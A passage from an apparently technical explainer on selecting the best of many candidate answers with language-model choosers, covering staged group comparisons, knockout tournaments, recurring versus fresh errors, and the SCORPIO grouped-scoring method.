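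If two options advance from each group, the correct one can survive a narrow loss in the first round. For a Luce chooser with w = 81, accuracy with 41 options is 67% in one pass, 84% if only the winners advance and 93% if the top two do. Yan and Guo didn't measure the accuracy of their procedure, because their benchmark has no questions with more than 16 options. The probabilities from the last round cover only the finalists, so users can't read them as probabilities over the full list.

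### When the same mistake recurs

All these gains require the chooser's errors to be independent between stages. If the chooser makes the same error about a candidate in every call, the candidate with the highest score, errors included, wins its group and then the final. The staged comparison therefore picks the same candidate as a single pass, and accuracy stays at 34%. The knockout and the vote fail in the same way.

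Fresh errors could produce the roughly 20-point improvements that Lin and colleagues report even without a size error. Setting a language model to give the same answer to the same prompt doesn't rule this out, because each new group makes a new prompt, on which the model can make a different error.

Buvanesh and colleagues measured how much of the error recurs. For each pair of a right and a wrong solution, let p be the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. They split it into two parts:

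$$p = p^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If p is 0.5, each is 0.25. As the model averages more scores, p moves towards 0 or 1 for most pairs. When p is 0, both parts are 0. When p is 1, the variance is 0 but the squared bias is 1, because the model always puts the wrong solution first.

SCORPIO, a method from Buvanesh and colleagues, randomly splits the solutions into groups, scores each group in one call, repeats this with new groups, and averages the scores. With 128 solutions in groups of four, a round takes 32 calls, while scoring each solution separately takes 128. On the mathematics and puzzle problems, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above the strongest alternative's. More rounds made the rankings more consistent, but the bias stopped falling. They estimate by extrapolation that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the ranking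 error as computation grows. SCORPIO's best accuracy was still on average 14.3 points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 solutions was right.

Larger groups didn't always help. On programming problems, groups of eight produced more bias than smaller groups, possibly because the comparison became harder. Separate scoring also produced more bias than joint scoring, so a moderate group size worked best.

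The draw can also affect the result, because a knockout removes a candidate after one loss. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) repeated its knockouts with five random draws and found only small changes. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%. However, most problems had several correct candidates, so one unlucky loss rarely removed every correct answer, as it would if there were only one.

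To look for a size fault, an experimenter can place the right answer and the wrong option that beat it in several different small groups. If the wrong option keeps winning, the error is a recurring one, and regrouping shouldn't correct it. If the right answer consistently wins in groups of 10 but consistently loses in many shuffled lists of 160, fresh errors can't explain the difference. Something about the longer list must have changed the comparison, though it could be the amount of text as well as the number of options.

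Staged comparison is also a poor fit for delivery routing, because the best stop depends on the other customers. Random groups of 10 would hide most of a stop's neighbours from the policy, and a final round among the group winners would still leave most of them out.
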